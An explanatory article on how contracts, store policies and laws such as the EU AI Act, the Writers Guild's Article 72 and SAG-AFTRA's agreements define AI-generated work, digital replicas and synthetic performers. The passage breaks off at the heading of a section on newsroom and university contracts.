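# How contracts and regulations define AI-generated work, and whether the definitions survive better tools

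## What the definitions decide and how they draw the line

Definitions of AI-generated work in contracts, laws, store policies and purchasing terms separate what a person made from what an artificial intelligence (AI) system made. Many also recognise a middle category, AI-assisted work, which a person made with AI help. Unions, regulators, online stores and public buyers each began writing their own definitions in earnest in 2023, after chatbots that could write a passable page became available to the public.

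It can be hard to say who made a page when a writer and a chatbot both worked on it. Suppose a writer drafts a page for a book about hospital waiting lists and asks a chatbot to make the page clearer. The chatbot returns her points in a new order and mostly in new sentences. She cuts two sentences, corrects a figure, rewords the ending and keeps the rest.

The answer on Amazon's self-publishing service, KDP, depends on which version of the page counts as the content. KDP classes text that a person created and an AI tool then refined as AI-assisted, and authors need not declare it. Text that the tool created is AI-generated, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Either description fits this page, because the chatbot improved the writer's text and also composed most of the sentences. Canadian authors face a stricter test if they want to advertise a book as human work. The Writers'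 Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program*, which opened in November 2026, allows AI for grammar checks, research or outlining but not for generating text, and the chatbot generated much of this page. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning among the changes that call for a machine-readable mark. If the rewrite went that far, the company behind the chatbot is legally required to mark the page, while the writer may have nothing to declare.

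Answers like these affect pay and credit, ownership, disclosure and eligibility. Pay and credit are affected wherever a contract rewards people for writing. Under the Hollywood screenwriters' contract of 2023, for example, AI text does not count as an earlier draft that would cut a human writer's fee. Copyright in the United States covers only expression that a person determined, so the writer might own her draft and her corrections but not the chatbot's sentences between them. Amazon and the European Union are concerned with disclosure. Eligibility rules determine whether she can sell the book, carry a label on its cover or apply for a grant, and an author can lose a contract over them. According to *AI Best Practices for Publishers*, a guide from the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, publishers have already cancelled several books for ostensibly containing AI text.

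The four answers can differ. For example, the writer could earn her full fee for a page in which she holds only a thin copyright.

### How much an AI system can help

Generative AI, which some contracts shorten to GAI, is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned from data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between layers of simple processing units when the model makes mistakes. Further training, some of it on human feedback, adapts the model to particular uses. The model then uses the patterns to respond to a user's request, known as a prompt. The request, the training examples and the computation all shape the wording, which is one reason the question of who wrote a text has no technical answer.

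Help from such a system varies by degree, with no natural break between one level and the next. The lowest level is checking spelling, which doesn't require a generative tool. The next levels are smoothing sentences and then reordering an argument. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reviews research on help ranging from correcting spelling to refining logic and flow. At higher levels, a person gives the system a draft to rewrite, an outline, or only a prompt.

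A single piece of work can involve several levels of this scale. Cable's *AI-generated content, trust and authorship* describes ten steps behind one article for a University of Kent blog. She wrote it by hand, had ChatGPT convert photographs of her notes into text, corrected the result, and approved or refused copy-edits one at a time. She then asked for criticism of her logic and made her own revisions. She occasionally pasted in a sentence from ChatGPT because it was clearer than hers. She regards herself as the author, and most readers would probably agree, but ChatGPT composed some of the article's sentences.

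Schemes that divide the scale into levels draw the lines in different places. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, quotes several three-level schemes for code contributions. The project kornia calls a contribution "AI-assisted" when AI helped with completion, refactoring (restructuring existing code) or drafts. Picoclaw has contributors declare code "mostly AI-generated" if AI produced the draft and a person then changed it significantly. In a third scheme, written around Anthropic's model Claude, "assisted" means that Claude wrote the code while the user gave directions. The same code could therefore be "assisted" in one project and "mostly AI-generated" in another, even if every contributor labels it honestly.

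The most extensive use of AI has also changed since Amazon introduced its definitions in September 2023. *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content* (Cader, 2023) reported their introduction. At that time, a person typed a prompt, received a few paragraphs or a picture, and assembled anything longer by hand. By late 2026, a person can give one instruction to an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer to plan and carry out many steps with little supervision.

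METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks this change. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in a human expert's time, that an agent completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its set of tasks could no longer measure them properly. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear right answers. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, so the estimates do not apply directly to a novel or a grant proposal. Even so, agents are clearly improving. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem,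 putting it into a form that a computer can check line by line.

Many of the definitions depend on a moment when the AI stopped and the person took over, or the reverse. There may be no such moment when an agent researches, drafts, checks and redrafts on one instruction, and there are hundreds when a word processor suggests phrases while someone types.

### The parts of a rule

Any rule about AI work has five parts. The trigger is what brings the rule into force, such as publishing a certain kind of text. The threshold is the amount of AI involvement above which the rule applies. Some rules ignore de minimis amounts, meaning those too small to count. An exemption excludes work the rule would otherwise cover. The burden of proof determines who must show what happened, and the enforcer is whoever can act on a breach.

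The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes a legal duty to label certain published text in the EU. The rule for the Canadian writers' voluntary logo also covers text, but the two differ greatly on these points.

| Part | European Commission: label on published text | The Writers' Union of Canada: Human Authored logo |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A professional user of AI publishes text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | An author registers a book in order to use the logo |
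| Threshold | AI generated or manipulated the text | AI generated text for the book |
| Exemption | A competent person reviewed the substance, or an editor controlled it, and someone holds legal responsibility for publication | Assistive uses, such as spelling and grammar checks, research, brainstorming and outlining |
| Burden of proof | The publisher, which can rely on an approved code of practice if it has signed it | The author, through a legal declaration |
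| Enforcer | Mainly national market surveillance authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The union, under the agreement its member signs |

The exemption can matter more than the threshold. The EU rule lets a newspaper publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor with the power to reject it reviewed its substance and someone is legally responsible for it. A spelling check does not count as review. Under the Canadian scheme, no amount of checking would qualify a book made that way. Thresholds can also treat the same act in opposite ways. Amazon counts a translation by an AI tool as AI-generated, while the European Commission put AI translation of text among the minor changes that need no mark.

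The Canadian scheme has met most resistance over the burden of proof. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, one of the scheme's makers, who blogs as The Book (and Bird) Room (2026), recalled that one of the first questions about the programme was how the union would verify honest use of the logo. The blogger criticises demands for absolute proof, as well as people who run other writers' books through AI detectors to expose them. The complaint about detectors is fair, but the declaration only puts the risk of a false statement on the author, and a buyer in a bookshop still cannot check it.

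### Marking and labelling

The EU AI Act's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* requires both marking and labelling. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the AI system, must mark its output with a machine-readable sign, such as a watermark or signed metadata. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, must label deepfakes and some published text with a notice that people can see or hear.

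If an advertising agency uses an image generator to show a celebrity holding a product she never touched, the company that supplies the generator has to embed a mark in the image and provide a way to detect it, because a mark that nobody can read does not satisfy the law. The agency also has to tell viewers that the image is AI-generated. It cannot rely on the hidden mark, because viewers would need a special tool to find it.

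The marking duty has gaps unrelated to how much the AI did. The European Commission excluded source code entirely. An agent's intermediate reasoning and its requests to websites are also excluded, but the duty covers the final text, sound or pictures it delivers to people. Output needs no mark when a system only corrects grammar or does other standard editing.

A mark records how content was produced, so it cannot settle who is paid or who owns the work. The Commission's guidelines also bar providers from processing information about the creator for this purpose. If a detector found a mark in the page about waiting lists, it would show that an AI system had produced words in it, but not who planned the argument or caught the wrong figure. Marks also need not follow the line the law draws. Cable noted that the watermarks Anthropic announced for Claude's output in August 2026 covered some categories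 of content that the EU's code of practice exempts.

### Five bases for the line

A threshold has to measure something, and rules about AI work measure one of five things or a mixture of them.

- The tool used: IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, a manifesto by European games unions, covers AI that produces text, pictures, videos or music from "limited inputs", usually prompts.
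- The process followed: Amazon separates text that a person wrote and a tool improved from text that a tool wrote and a person improved.
- The human contribution: the Canadian writers' union requires a text to be the author's own intellectual creation, the result of skill, labour and judgment.
- The effect on the audience: an AI-made video counts as a deepfake in the EU only if it resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.
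- The person responsible: the EU's exemption for reviewed text depends on someone who bears legal responsibility for publishing it.

A rule based on tools is the simplest to apply because it requires only the name of the software, but it treats very different acts alike. *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a commentary of March 2026, gives the example of a photographer who uses generative AI to remove a power line from a landscape and a propagandist who uses it to fabricate a picture of a politician. The first draft of the EU's code of practice tried to separate such cases into "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", but the second draft dropped these categories. The commentary's criticism that nobody had supplied criteria was fair in March but has been less so since July, when the Commission published lists of edits that do and do not need a mark. But those lists apply only to marking, and borderline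 cases still require individual judgment.

A definition based on process draws finer distinctions, but applying it requires a record of who did what, and in which order. It can also give odd results. One author might draft a page and have a chatbot polish it thoroughly, while another has the chatbot draft the page and then replaces nearly every sentence. Under Amazon's wording, the first page is AI-assisted and the second is AI-generated, even if the second contains more of its author's own words.

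Human contribution comes closer to what most people mean by authorship, but it is a matter of degree that somebody has to judge. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating it by dividing the information that the person's input shares with the finished output by all the information in the output. A detailed draft that leaves the model few choices scores high, and a one-line prompt for a long essay scores close to zero. The ratio measures how far the input determined the output, which is not quite the same as creativity, so someone who pasted in another writer's article would score as high as its author.

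The other two bases mostly don't depend on how the work was made. A test of audience effect depends on what viewers expect, so ordinary special effects in a feature film are unlikely to count as deepfakes, while the same footage in a news bulletin could. A test of responsibility requires a person with the authority to approve or reject the work, and it gives the same result whether the AI wrote one sentence or all of them. Many rules combine bases. The EU's duty to label text, for example, depends on how the text was made, but a publisher is exempt if it has properly reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it.

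## The Hollywood screenwriters' contract

Hollywood's screenwriters, represented by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), struck for 148 days in 2023 in one of the first major labour disputes over generative AI. Fortune (2023) reported that no issue resonated more during the strike than the use of AI in script writing. The writers' contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, sets minimum fees and basic rights for writers at the studios, which bargain together as the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The settlement added Article 72, on generative AI. Studios may still use AI to write scripts, but they can't pay the next human writer they hire less because of it.

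### The definition

In the first paragraph of Article 72 of the WGA's memorandum of agreement (2023), the two sides acknowledge that definitions of generative AI vary and agree on a general one: "a subset of artificial intelligence that learns patterns from data and produces content". The content is based on those patterns and can include written material, and the system "may employ algorithmic methods". The examples are ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney and Dall-E. The definition excludes "traditional AI", which covers both the technologies behind computer-generated imagery and visual effects and systems "programmed to perform operational and analytical functions".

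This definition classifies systems regardless of how people use them. That was easier in 2023, when a chatbot and an effects program were clearly different products. A chatbot that checks a script for continuity errors is doing analytical work, but it is still a generative system. The blurred distinction does not affect authorship, because neither kind of AI is a writer under Article 72. It matters more for pay and permission, since only generative AI triggers the rules on fees and requires the studio's consent. The consent rule has no exception for minor uses, so read literally, it requires a writer to get permission before accepting a phrase that a generative tool in her word processor suggests.

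### Why AI is "not a writer"

Under the WGA's basic agreement, fees, credits and rights depend on a writer producing "literary material", which Article 1 defines with a list that includes stories, treatments, screenplays, dialogue, plots and outlines. A writer is a person whom a company employs to write such material, and the term already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor". Article 72 adds that an AI system is not a person, so it cannot be a writer and nothing it writes is literary material.

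This is meant to stop AI text from reducing what the next writer earns, as existing text often does. Assigned material is text that a company gives a writer to work from, and it can lower the fee. According to the WGA's survival guide for writers, source material generally comes from outside the guild's jurisdiction, as an unsolicited screenplay might, or is already public as a novel, comic book or play. If the source material contains a narrative, the adapting writer cannot receive a story credit under the WGA's credit table.

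Separated rights belong to the writer of an original story who also receives a story credit. The WGA's guide to separated rights lists the main ones as the rights to publish the script and to stage it. The writer also receives payments for sequels and can usually buy back an original script if nobody has produced it within five years. A writer can lose all of this if the studio assigned the story from outside the guild's jurisdiction.

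Without Article 72, a studio could generate a screenplay, call it assigned material and hire a writer for a cheap rewrite. Under the article, AI text does not count as assigned material when the parties determine pay or as source material when they determine credit, and it cannot disqualify a writer from separated rights. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), a legal commentary, describes the first two rules as barriers to "diminishing" a writer's pay and credit. An amateur's unsolicited screenplay still counts as source material, so the contract gives AI text a lower standing than any human text. John Rogers, a member of the guild's board, defended this to LAist, arguing that AI output is not creative work and cannot stand on its own, so nobody should treat it like a book to be adapted.

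In May 2023 the guild proposed that AI could not write or rewrite literary material, that AI output could not be source material, and that nobody could train AI on scripts covered by the agreement, according to the WGA's comparison of proposals and final terms (2023). The studios rejected all of this and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. By September the first two bans had been replaced with statements that AI is not a writer and that AI text does not count as source material. Each side reserved its legal position on training. The guild also gained a rule that no company may require a writer to use a program that generates script text, and a right to meetings twice a year.

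A rule about counting was probably the most the guild could get. It protects fees well but jobs less well, because the pay rules apply only when a company gives AI text to a writer. A studio that films an AI script without hiring a writer owes nothing under Article 72, although the script might have no copyright because no human wrote it. In the same deal, the guild also won minimum staff sizes to protect television jobs. A series of seven to twelve episodes, for example, needs at least five writers unless one person writes the whole season.

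### The price of an AI screenplay

In Article 72's first worked example, a studio generates a complete screenplay with AI and asks a writer to rewrite it. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) lists the fees that apply until 1 May 2027. For a film with a budget of $5 million or more, the studio must pay the writer at least $103,822 for a screenplay without a treatment (a prose version of the story), plus $23,077 because there is no assigned material. The total, $126,899, equals the minimum for an original screenplay written from scratch. The AMPTP (2026) rate sheet lists the same $23,077 supplement under the same heading.

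If a guild member had written the first draft, the minimum for rewriting it would be $46,152. The AI draft raises the next writer's minimum by $80,747. Since May 2026, a higher minimum has also applied to a "page-one rewrite", in which the studio tells the writer to replace all or nearly all of a script, but only if the writer's contract uses that term.

| | Rewriting an unpublished AI screenplay | Rewriting a guild member's screenplay | Page-one rewrite of a guild member's screenplay |
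|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum fee, budget of $5 million or more | $126,899 | $46,152 | $57,500 |
| Minimum fee, smaller budget | $61,990 | $30,273 | $31,500 |
| Effect of the earlier draft on credit | None | The first writer competes for credit | The first writer competes for credit |
| Separated rights | The AI draft cannot disqualify her | Depends on her winning a story credit | Depends on her winning a story credit |

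She may also be entitled to a rewrite job. A studio that hires someone for a first draft at up to 225% of the minimum must also hire that writer for a rewrite. WGA's *The Writers' Deal Hub* puts that limit at $285,523 for an original screenplay without a treatment. The guild considers a writer who receives an AI screenplay to be the screenplay's first writer. If that is right, the guarantee should apply to her and bring her minimum pay to $173,051, though the worked example doesn't mention it.

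Credit can be worth more than the fee. Credited writers receive 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts when a film goes to television or streaming, or $120,000 on $10 million. Because the AI draft does not count, the writer who reworked it has no earlier author to share with. If the studio later hires a second writer, that writer gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, and the first writer's version counts in the decision on credit. The result is fair to the first writer but gives audiences little information, since she could receive a "Written by" credit for a film that keeps many of the AI's lines.

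The second worked example in Article 72 applies the same logic to television. A studio gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay (a television script). The studio must pay the writer at least the minimum for both story and teleplay. For an hour of prime-time network drama, that minimum is now $47,460, compared with $31,225 for the teleplay alone.

All these amounts are minimums. A writer who can negotiate several times the minimum gains little money from the clause, but she still benefits from the rules on credit and separated rights.

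### When the writer uses AI

The contract treats AI text differently if a writer produced it. She must get the company's consent before using generative AI and must follow its policies on matters such as privacy and copyright. She may choose not to use AI, but the company can refuse to let her use it. If the company agrees, anything she prepares with AI or adds AI text to "shall be considered literary material and not material 'produced' by GAI".

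If an executive types a prompt into a chatbot and sends the result to a writer, the text is AI-produced, and the writer earns the full screenplay fee for rewriting it. If the writer types the same prompt with permission and works the same text into her script, the script is hers. She keeps her fee and her claim to credit, and the next writer gets only a rewrite fee. The classification depends on who used the tool and with whose permission, and nobody measures how much of the wording came from the system. Amazon's rule on edited AI text would put many of the same pages in the opposite category.

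It is unclear whether a writer who uses AI has to change its text at all. Abramovitch, a lawyer who wrote about the deal for the firm Gowling WLG, read it as requiring a human author to edit AI material before it becomes literary material. She suggested that the studios may have found a way to use AI in script writing and still keep copyright. But the paragraph on consent covers a writer who uses AI "in the course of preparing" written material, and it does not mention editing. A studio could still argue that someone who forwarded raw output had not prepared anything. The article contains no numerical threshold or test that would settle the argument.

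This was a sensible way to protect writers who experiment with AI, since a single generated paragraph might otherwise have put a whole script's status in doubt. But a script can now count as "literary material" even if a person didn't write most of it.

### Where the wording runs out

The pay rules cover only AI material "which has not been previously published or exploited". Suppose a stranger sells an AI-generated novel online and a studio buys the film rights. Because the screenwriter is then adapting a published book, her minimum pay falls from $126,899 to $103,822, she cannot receive a story credit, and she will probably lose separated rights. The studios promised not to publish AI material to evade the clause. That should stop a studio from first posting its own draft on a website, if the guild can prove the motive, but it does not affect a book that someone else published for ordinary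 reasons. Online stores now sell many AI-generated books, so this gap has grown since 2023.

The case is harder when a producer tidies up an AI screenplay before the writer sees it. Article 1 lets some producers change dialogue, narration or action without counting as writers, as long as they leave the plot, story line and relationships between characters largely intact. Article 72 does not specify how much human revision stops a text from being "produced by GAI", so a studio might present the polished draft as the producer's own and offer a rewrite fee. The guild would have the better argument, because only a writer's use of AI turns the result into literary material, and these light changes do not make the producer a writer. If the producer significantly changes the plot, the agreement does cover that work, and the studio owes the producer a writer's minimum.

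The guild describes the duty to disclose more broadly than the contract does. Its page *Artificial Intelligence* tells members that a company must disclose material that AI generated or that incorporates AI-generated text, and its magazine, *Written By*, uses similar words. The contract refers only to written material "produced by GAI". A lightly revised AI draft clearly falls under the guild's version but only arguably under the contract's.

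Studios can also use AI in the middle of a project. The final contract does not ban AI from rewriting material, although LAist reported that it did; that ban was in the May proposal. If a writer delivers a script and the studio has a model rewrite it, neither worked example applies, because in both of them the AI text is the only material the writer receives. The next human writer would probably get the ordinary $46,152, since a person's script lies underneath. The AI rewrite would not affect pay or credit, but the studio would have saved the cost of one rewrite. Apart from the guaranteed second job for a first-draft writer, nothing in Article 72 prevents this.

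A writer who secretly has a chatbot draft her scenes breaks the consent rule, but Article 72 names no penalty and does not clearly classify the script. The paragraph that protects writers who have permission does not cover her. Whether the script counts as "produced" by AI depends on how much of the work she did herself, and there is no threshold for that. If nobody notices, the studio will treat the script as human work, pay her in full and perhaps hire a second writer at the rewrite minimum. If the truth comes out later, the second writer could claim the $80,747 difference from the studio, even though it did not know about the AI use.

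That claim is possible because the disclosure duty has no exception for a company that did not know. The contract doesn't require the company to ask its producers or earlier writers, test a script or keep records. In practice, a writer learns only what the company already knows, which is little if the company doesn't ask. The guild can raise the matter at its twice-yearly meetings, and it keeps its right under American labour law to request information it needs to enforce the article, but both help only if the company has a record to hand over.

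A studio could also avoid the duty by sending AI-generated notes on a draft, because the duty applies only when the studio instructs a writer to use AI material as the basis for a script. An executive could paste a screenplay into a chatbot and send the writer ten pages of its criticism. Article 1 does not treat suggestions to a writer as writing, so these pages would probably not trigger the duty, even if they included a new ending.

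### The 2026 agreement

The current contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and leaves the definition unchanged. According to the WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026), only paragraph G of Article 72, which covers meetings, changed. A company must now notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside firm a licence to use writers' scripts to train an AI system that is commercially available to the public, for the purpose of creating new outputs. The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including payment to writers, "if any". A studio that trains its own model on its own scripts does not have to notify the guild. The contract provides only for a discussion of payment, although the guild's AI page suggests that the notice itself covers payment to writers.

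Negotiators therefore passed up the chance to explain "produced by GAI" or to cover hybrid scripts. The guild had other priorities. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains that the negotiators accepted a four-year term instead of a shorter one to obtain the contributions that the writers' health fund needed. The 2023 wording will therefore stay in force until 2030, however the tools change.

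An arbitrator could still clarify the definition. Article 72 does not exempt it from the agreement's grievance and arbitration procedure, whereas the 2026 text expressly exempts a new rule about notices to producers. The guild's AI page, updated on 13 November 2026, lists court briefs, letters and support for legislation but no grievance or arbitration over the definition. The page covers policy work, so it might not include a confidential case. The guild asks members who encounter AI at work to contact its research and public policy department.

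## Actors' contracts: digital replicas and synthetic performers

Hollywood's actors struck in the same year as the screenwriters but faced a different problem, because AI can copy an actor or invent a person to take her place. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, the memorandum of agreement between the actors' union and the studios, covers both copies of real actors, which it calls digital replicas, and invented people, which it calls synthetic performers. It defines generative AI in nearly the same way as the writers' agreement, but the definition matters less here because a copy of an actor counts as a replica whatever digital technology the studio used.

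### Copies of real actors

An employment-based digital replica is a copy of an actor's voice or likeness that a studio makes in connection with her job on a film or series. She must physically take part in making it, usually by being scanned, and the copy must be for scenes or sound that she did not perform.

An independently created digital replica can be made without the actor's participation. It must be intended to give, and must give, the clear impression of a real performer whom people can recognise. It must also play a character rather than the actor, who must not have been hired for that role. For example, a studio makes one if it generates a famous actor's face for a villain without hiring the actor to play the part.

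If a studio wants to scan an actor, it must normally give her 48 hours' notice, get her signed consent and pay her for the time. It must get her consent again to put the replica in new footage, and give a "reasonably specific description" of the use. It must then pay her for the days it estimates she would have worked in person. If she spends one day on set and her replica appears in scenes that would have taken four more, she is due five days' pay. She also receives residuals, the payments for later showings, as if she had performed the scenes. But suppose a guest star on a flat deal for an hour-long episode works three days and her replica does the equivalent of another three. She earns nothing extra if the deal would have covered all six.

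A studio needs an actor's new consent to use her digital replica in another film, and it generally cannot ask for that consent when it first hires her. She has less bargaining power over a replica for the original film, because a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to one, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024).

For an independently created replica, the studio must get the actor's consent and negotiate a fee, but the 2023 agreement set no minimum fee. Parody, criticism, docudrama and other uses that the First Amendment protects need no consent.

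### The invented actor

A synthetic performer is a "digitally-created asset" that meets four conditions. The table separates the first condition into its two parts. The examples are about an AI-generated doctor in a hospital drama.

| Condition | A character that fails it | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gives "the clear impression that the asset is a natural performer" | The doctor is a talking dragon | None of these rules, since studios have long generated non-human characters |
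| "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer" | The studio gives the doctor a well-known actor's face | That actor's consent and a negotiated fee |
| "not voiced by a natural person" | A hired actor speaks the doctor's lines | The voice actor's ordinary contract |
| "not a Digital Replica" | The studio builds the doctor from a scan of a cast member | The scanned actor's consent and pay |
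| "no employment arrangement for the motion picture exists" with a human actor playing the role | An actor plays the doctor on set and AI changes her face | The rules on altering her performance |

If the doctor meets every condition and takes a role that a union actor would otherwise have played, the studio must notify SAG-AFTRA and give the union a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" mean that the studio has to negotiate but may not have to pay.

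Hiring a human voice actor is therefore enough to remove the union's right to notice, even if AI generated the doctor's face, body and movements. That makes sense if the aim is to ensure that somebody gets paid, but less for the on-camera actor who lost the part, since voicing the doctor is probably less work than playing her.

SAG-AFTRA describes synthetic performers more narrowly than the contract does. Its *AI Basics* calls a synthetic performer "a wholly new creation" that is not based on an actual performer, while the contract only requires that nobody can recognise an actual performer in it. A face generated by a model trained on thousands of actors could therefore meet the contract's requirement but arguably not fit the union's description.

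A special rule for composites applies if a producer names an actor and one of her main facial features in a prompt, and the result has recognisably her eyes, nose, mouth or ears. The producer must then get her consent and bargain with her, and do the same with every other actor whose features it used this way. A producer that has done this owes the union no further discussion or payment under the section, so an agreement with one actor could replace a negotiation with the union. Because the rule depends on what the prompt names, a producer who uploads a photograph without a name, or describes a pair of eyes until the model reproduces them, may escape it.

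### What changed in 2026

The next film and television agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it on 4 June, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026), and Screen Daily reported that 91.4% voted in favour. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes to the definitions and to their contractual effects.

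| Subject | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for an invented actor | "Synthetic Performer" | "Synthetic" |
| Replica of an actor employed on the film | Made with her "physical participation" | Also counts if made from the film's own footage, without a scan |
| "Scripted", in the exemption for alterations | Not defined | Only a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene |
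| Independently created replica | Consent and a freely negotiated fee | Consent, at least the day performer rate, and residuals where a human would earn them |
| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that begin shooting on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Invented actor in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Also a commitment to use one only if it brings "significant additional value" |

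The change on scanning closed a gap in the 2023 wording. A studio could have argued that a replica built from existing footage was not employment-based, because the actor had not taken part in making it, and not independently created, because she was employed in the role.

The name change is mostly symbolic, because the tests in the agents' summary are the same as before. The value test matters more, but it is the vaguest part of the deal. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the two sides did not agree on what "significant additional value" means. The producer must show that the invented actor adds something that a replica of a real actor could not. This undermines the usual argument that a stunt is too dangerous for a person, since a replica can't be hurt either. If the union wins in arbitration, damages can exceed what an actor would have earned.

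The union had been expected to propose a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", under which a production would pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Advertisers had already accepted a version of the rule in the 2025 commercials contract. According to DLA Piper (2025), a producer who puts a synthetic performer in an advertisement with at least one human principal on camera must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions.

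### Video games

SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new video game agreement in July 2025, after a dispute in which AI was a central issue. Its definition of a replica depends on the source material. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes a vocal replica as an AI voice made primarily from an actor's union-covered work and used to generate new dialogue. A visual replica counts only if the developer uses it for scripted cinematic content, which seems to leave out ordinary gameplay. An independently created replica comes from non-union recordings or from typing the actor's name into a generative tool.

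"Recognizable" also became the stricter-sounding "objectively identifiable". Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that the agreement does not define the new phrase and appears to exempt a performance that nobody can identify. This matters more in games than in films, because players often hear actors as creatures. Under the employers' *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), actors are paid for each line a replica performs, and a line can be ten words or a single monster sound. A developer would owe that payment for a roar only if it were identifiable as a particular actor's, "including in the role of a character". Records of whose voice was used to make the replica would settle such a case better than listening to it.

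Television animation took the opposite approach. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) reports that under the new contract, a replica no longer has to sound like the actor's natural voice to count as one, which protects actors who perform in character voices.

Neither law firm lists synthetic performers among the categories in the games agreement. In their proposal, the employers acknowledged that generative AI could affect actors' jobs but included no duty to notify the union about an invented character.

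### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated "actress" whose 2025 debut provoked a backlash from SAG-AFTRA. If a studio cast Norwood as a doctor, with a generated face and voice, the character would meet all the conditions for a synthetic performer. The studio would have to notify the union, bargain, and show what Norwood adds that a replica of a real actor would not. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects that process to take about a month, and the delay could deter studios more than the cost. He also suggested that a producer might want a synthetic performer to play a synthetic character, so the studio would have a better case if Norwood played an android.

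If the studio hires someone to voice Norwood, the character is no longer a synthetic performer. If it deliberately gives Norwood a known actress's face, the character becomes a replica and the actress can refuse. If the resemblance is accidental, Norwood could not be a synthetic performer, because the actress would be recognisable, but it would not be an independently created replica either, because the studio never intended the likeness. On a literal reading, neither set of rules applies, and the actress would have to rely on the general law about using a person's likeness.

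The agreement binds only producers who have signed it, so a company outside it could star Norwood in a film and owe the union nothing. But Stage 101's *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios in bid to avoid strikes* reports that new Oscar rules make synthetic actors ineligible.

### New York's advertising law

New York law also uses the term "synthetic performer", but with a different meaning. An amendment to the state's General Business Law, signed in December 2025 and in force since 9 June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers conspicuously. It defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created or modified with generative AI or a software algorithm and intended to look like a human performer who can't be identified as any real one. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each one after that.

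New York's statute has no condition about voices or employment. If Norwood appeared in a shampoo advertisement with a hired actor's voice, the union's film contract would not treat the character as a synthetic performer, but New York would still require a label. The rules differ because the contract is meant to protect actors' work, and the voice actor still does part of it, while the law is meant to inform viewers that the woman in the advertisement doesn't exist.

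The duty applies only to advertisers who actually know that they are using a synthetic performer, so a brand whose agency didn't tell it may have a defence. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a human performer's speech, and advertisements for films, games and similar works that use a synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself. It doesn't require a label on a replica of a real star, because viewers can identify the star. New York's older privacy law instead requires an advertiser to get a living person's written consent.

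The penalties are too small to worry a large advertiser, though a public finding that it hid a fake model might.

### Why a face is easier than a paragraph

An arbitrator deciding whether a character is a replica can watch the scene and compare it with other footage of the actor. A similar comparison can't show whether a chatbot wrote a paragraph, because a person may write the same sentences. The actor also has a reason to complain and can often recognise the copy herself. If the studio hired or scanned her, it will have contracts and payroll records.

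The test should also still work as the tools improve. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between what replicas and synthetic performers can do. They differ because a real person has rights over a replica's voice and likeness, and a better video model does not change that.

However, a test based on recognition protects famous people best. The film contract does not specify who has to recognise the actor, and an unknown actor could struggle to show that anybody would. The 2023 agreement's rules on replica use also do not apply to scenes in which nobody could recognise the performer, such as those of a masked character.

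Altered performances are harder still, because a studio needs an actor's consent to alter her recorded performance unless the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". If the script calls for a doctor to cry and the actor chooses to play the scene dry-eyed, the studio could add tears and argue that the scene is now as scripted. The 2026 definition of "scripted" stops the studio from rewriting the script afterwards to justify the change, but doesn't help her if the tears were in the pages she received. The 2023 agreement also exempts changes to pitch, tone and timing, and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration", without limiting how many a studio can make to one performance. However many it makes, the doctor does not become a synthetic performer, because an actor was hired for the role. To be protected, the actor has to show that the studio went beyond these exemptions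 without her consent.

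## Newsroom and university contracts: defining the human job

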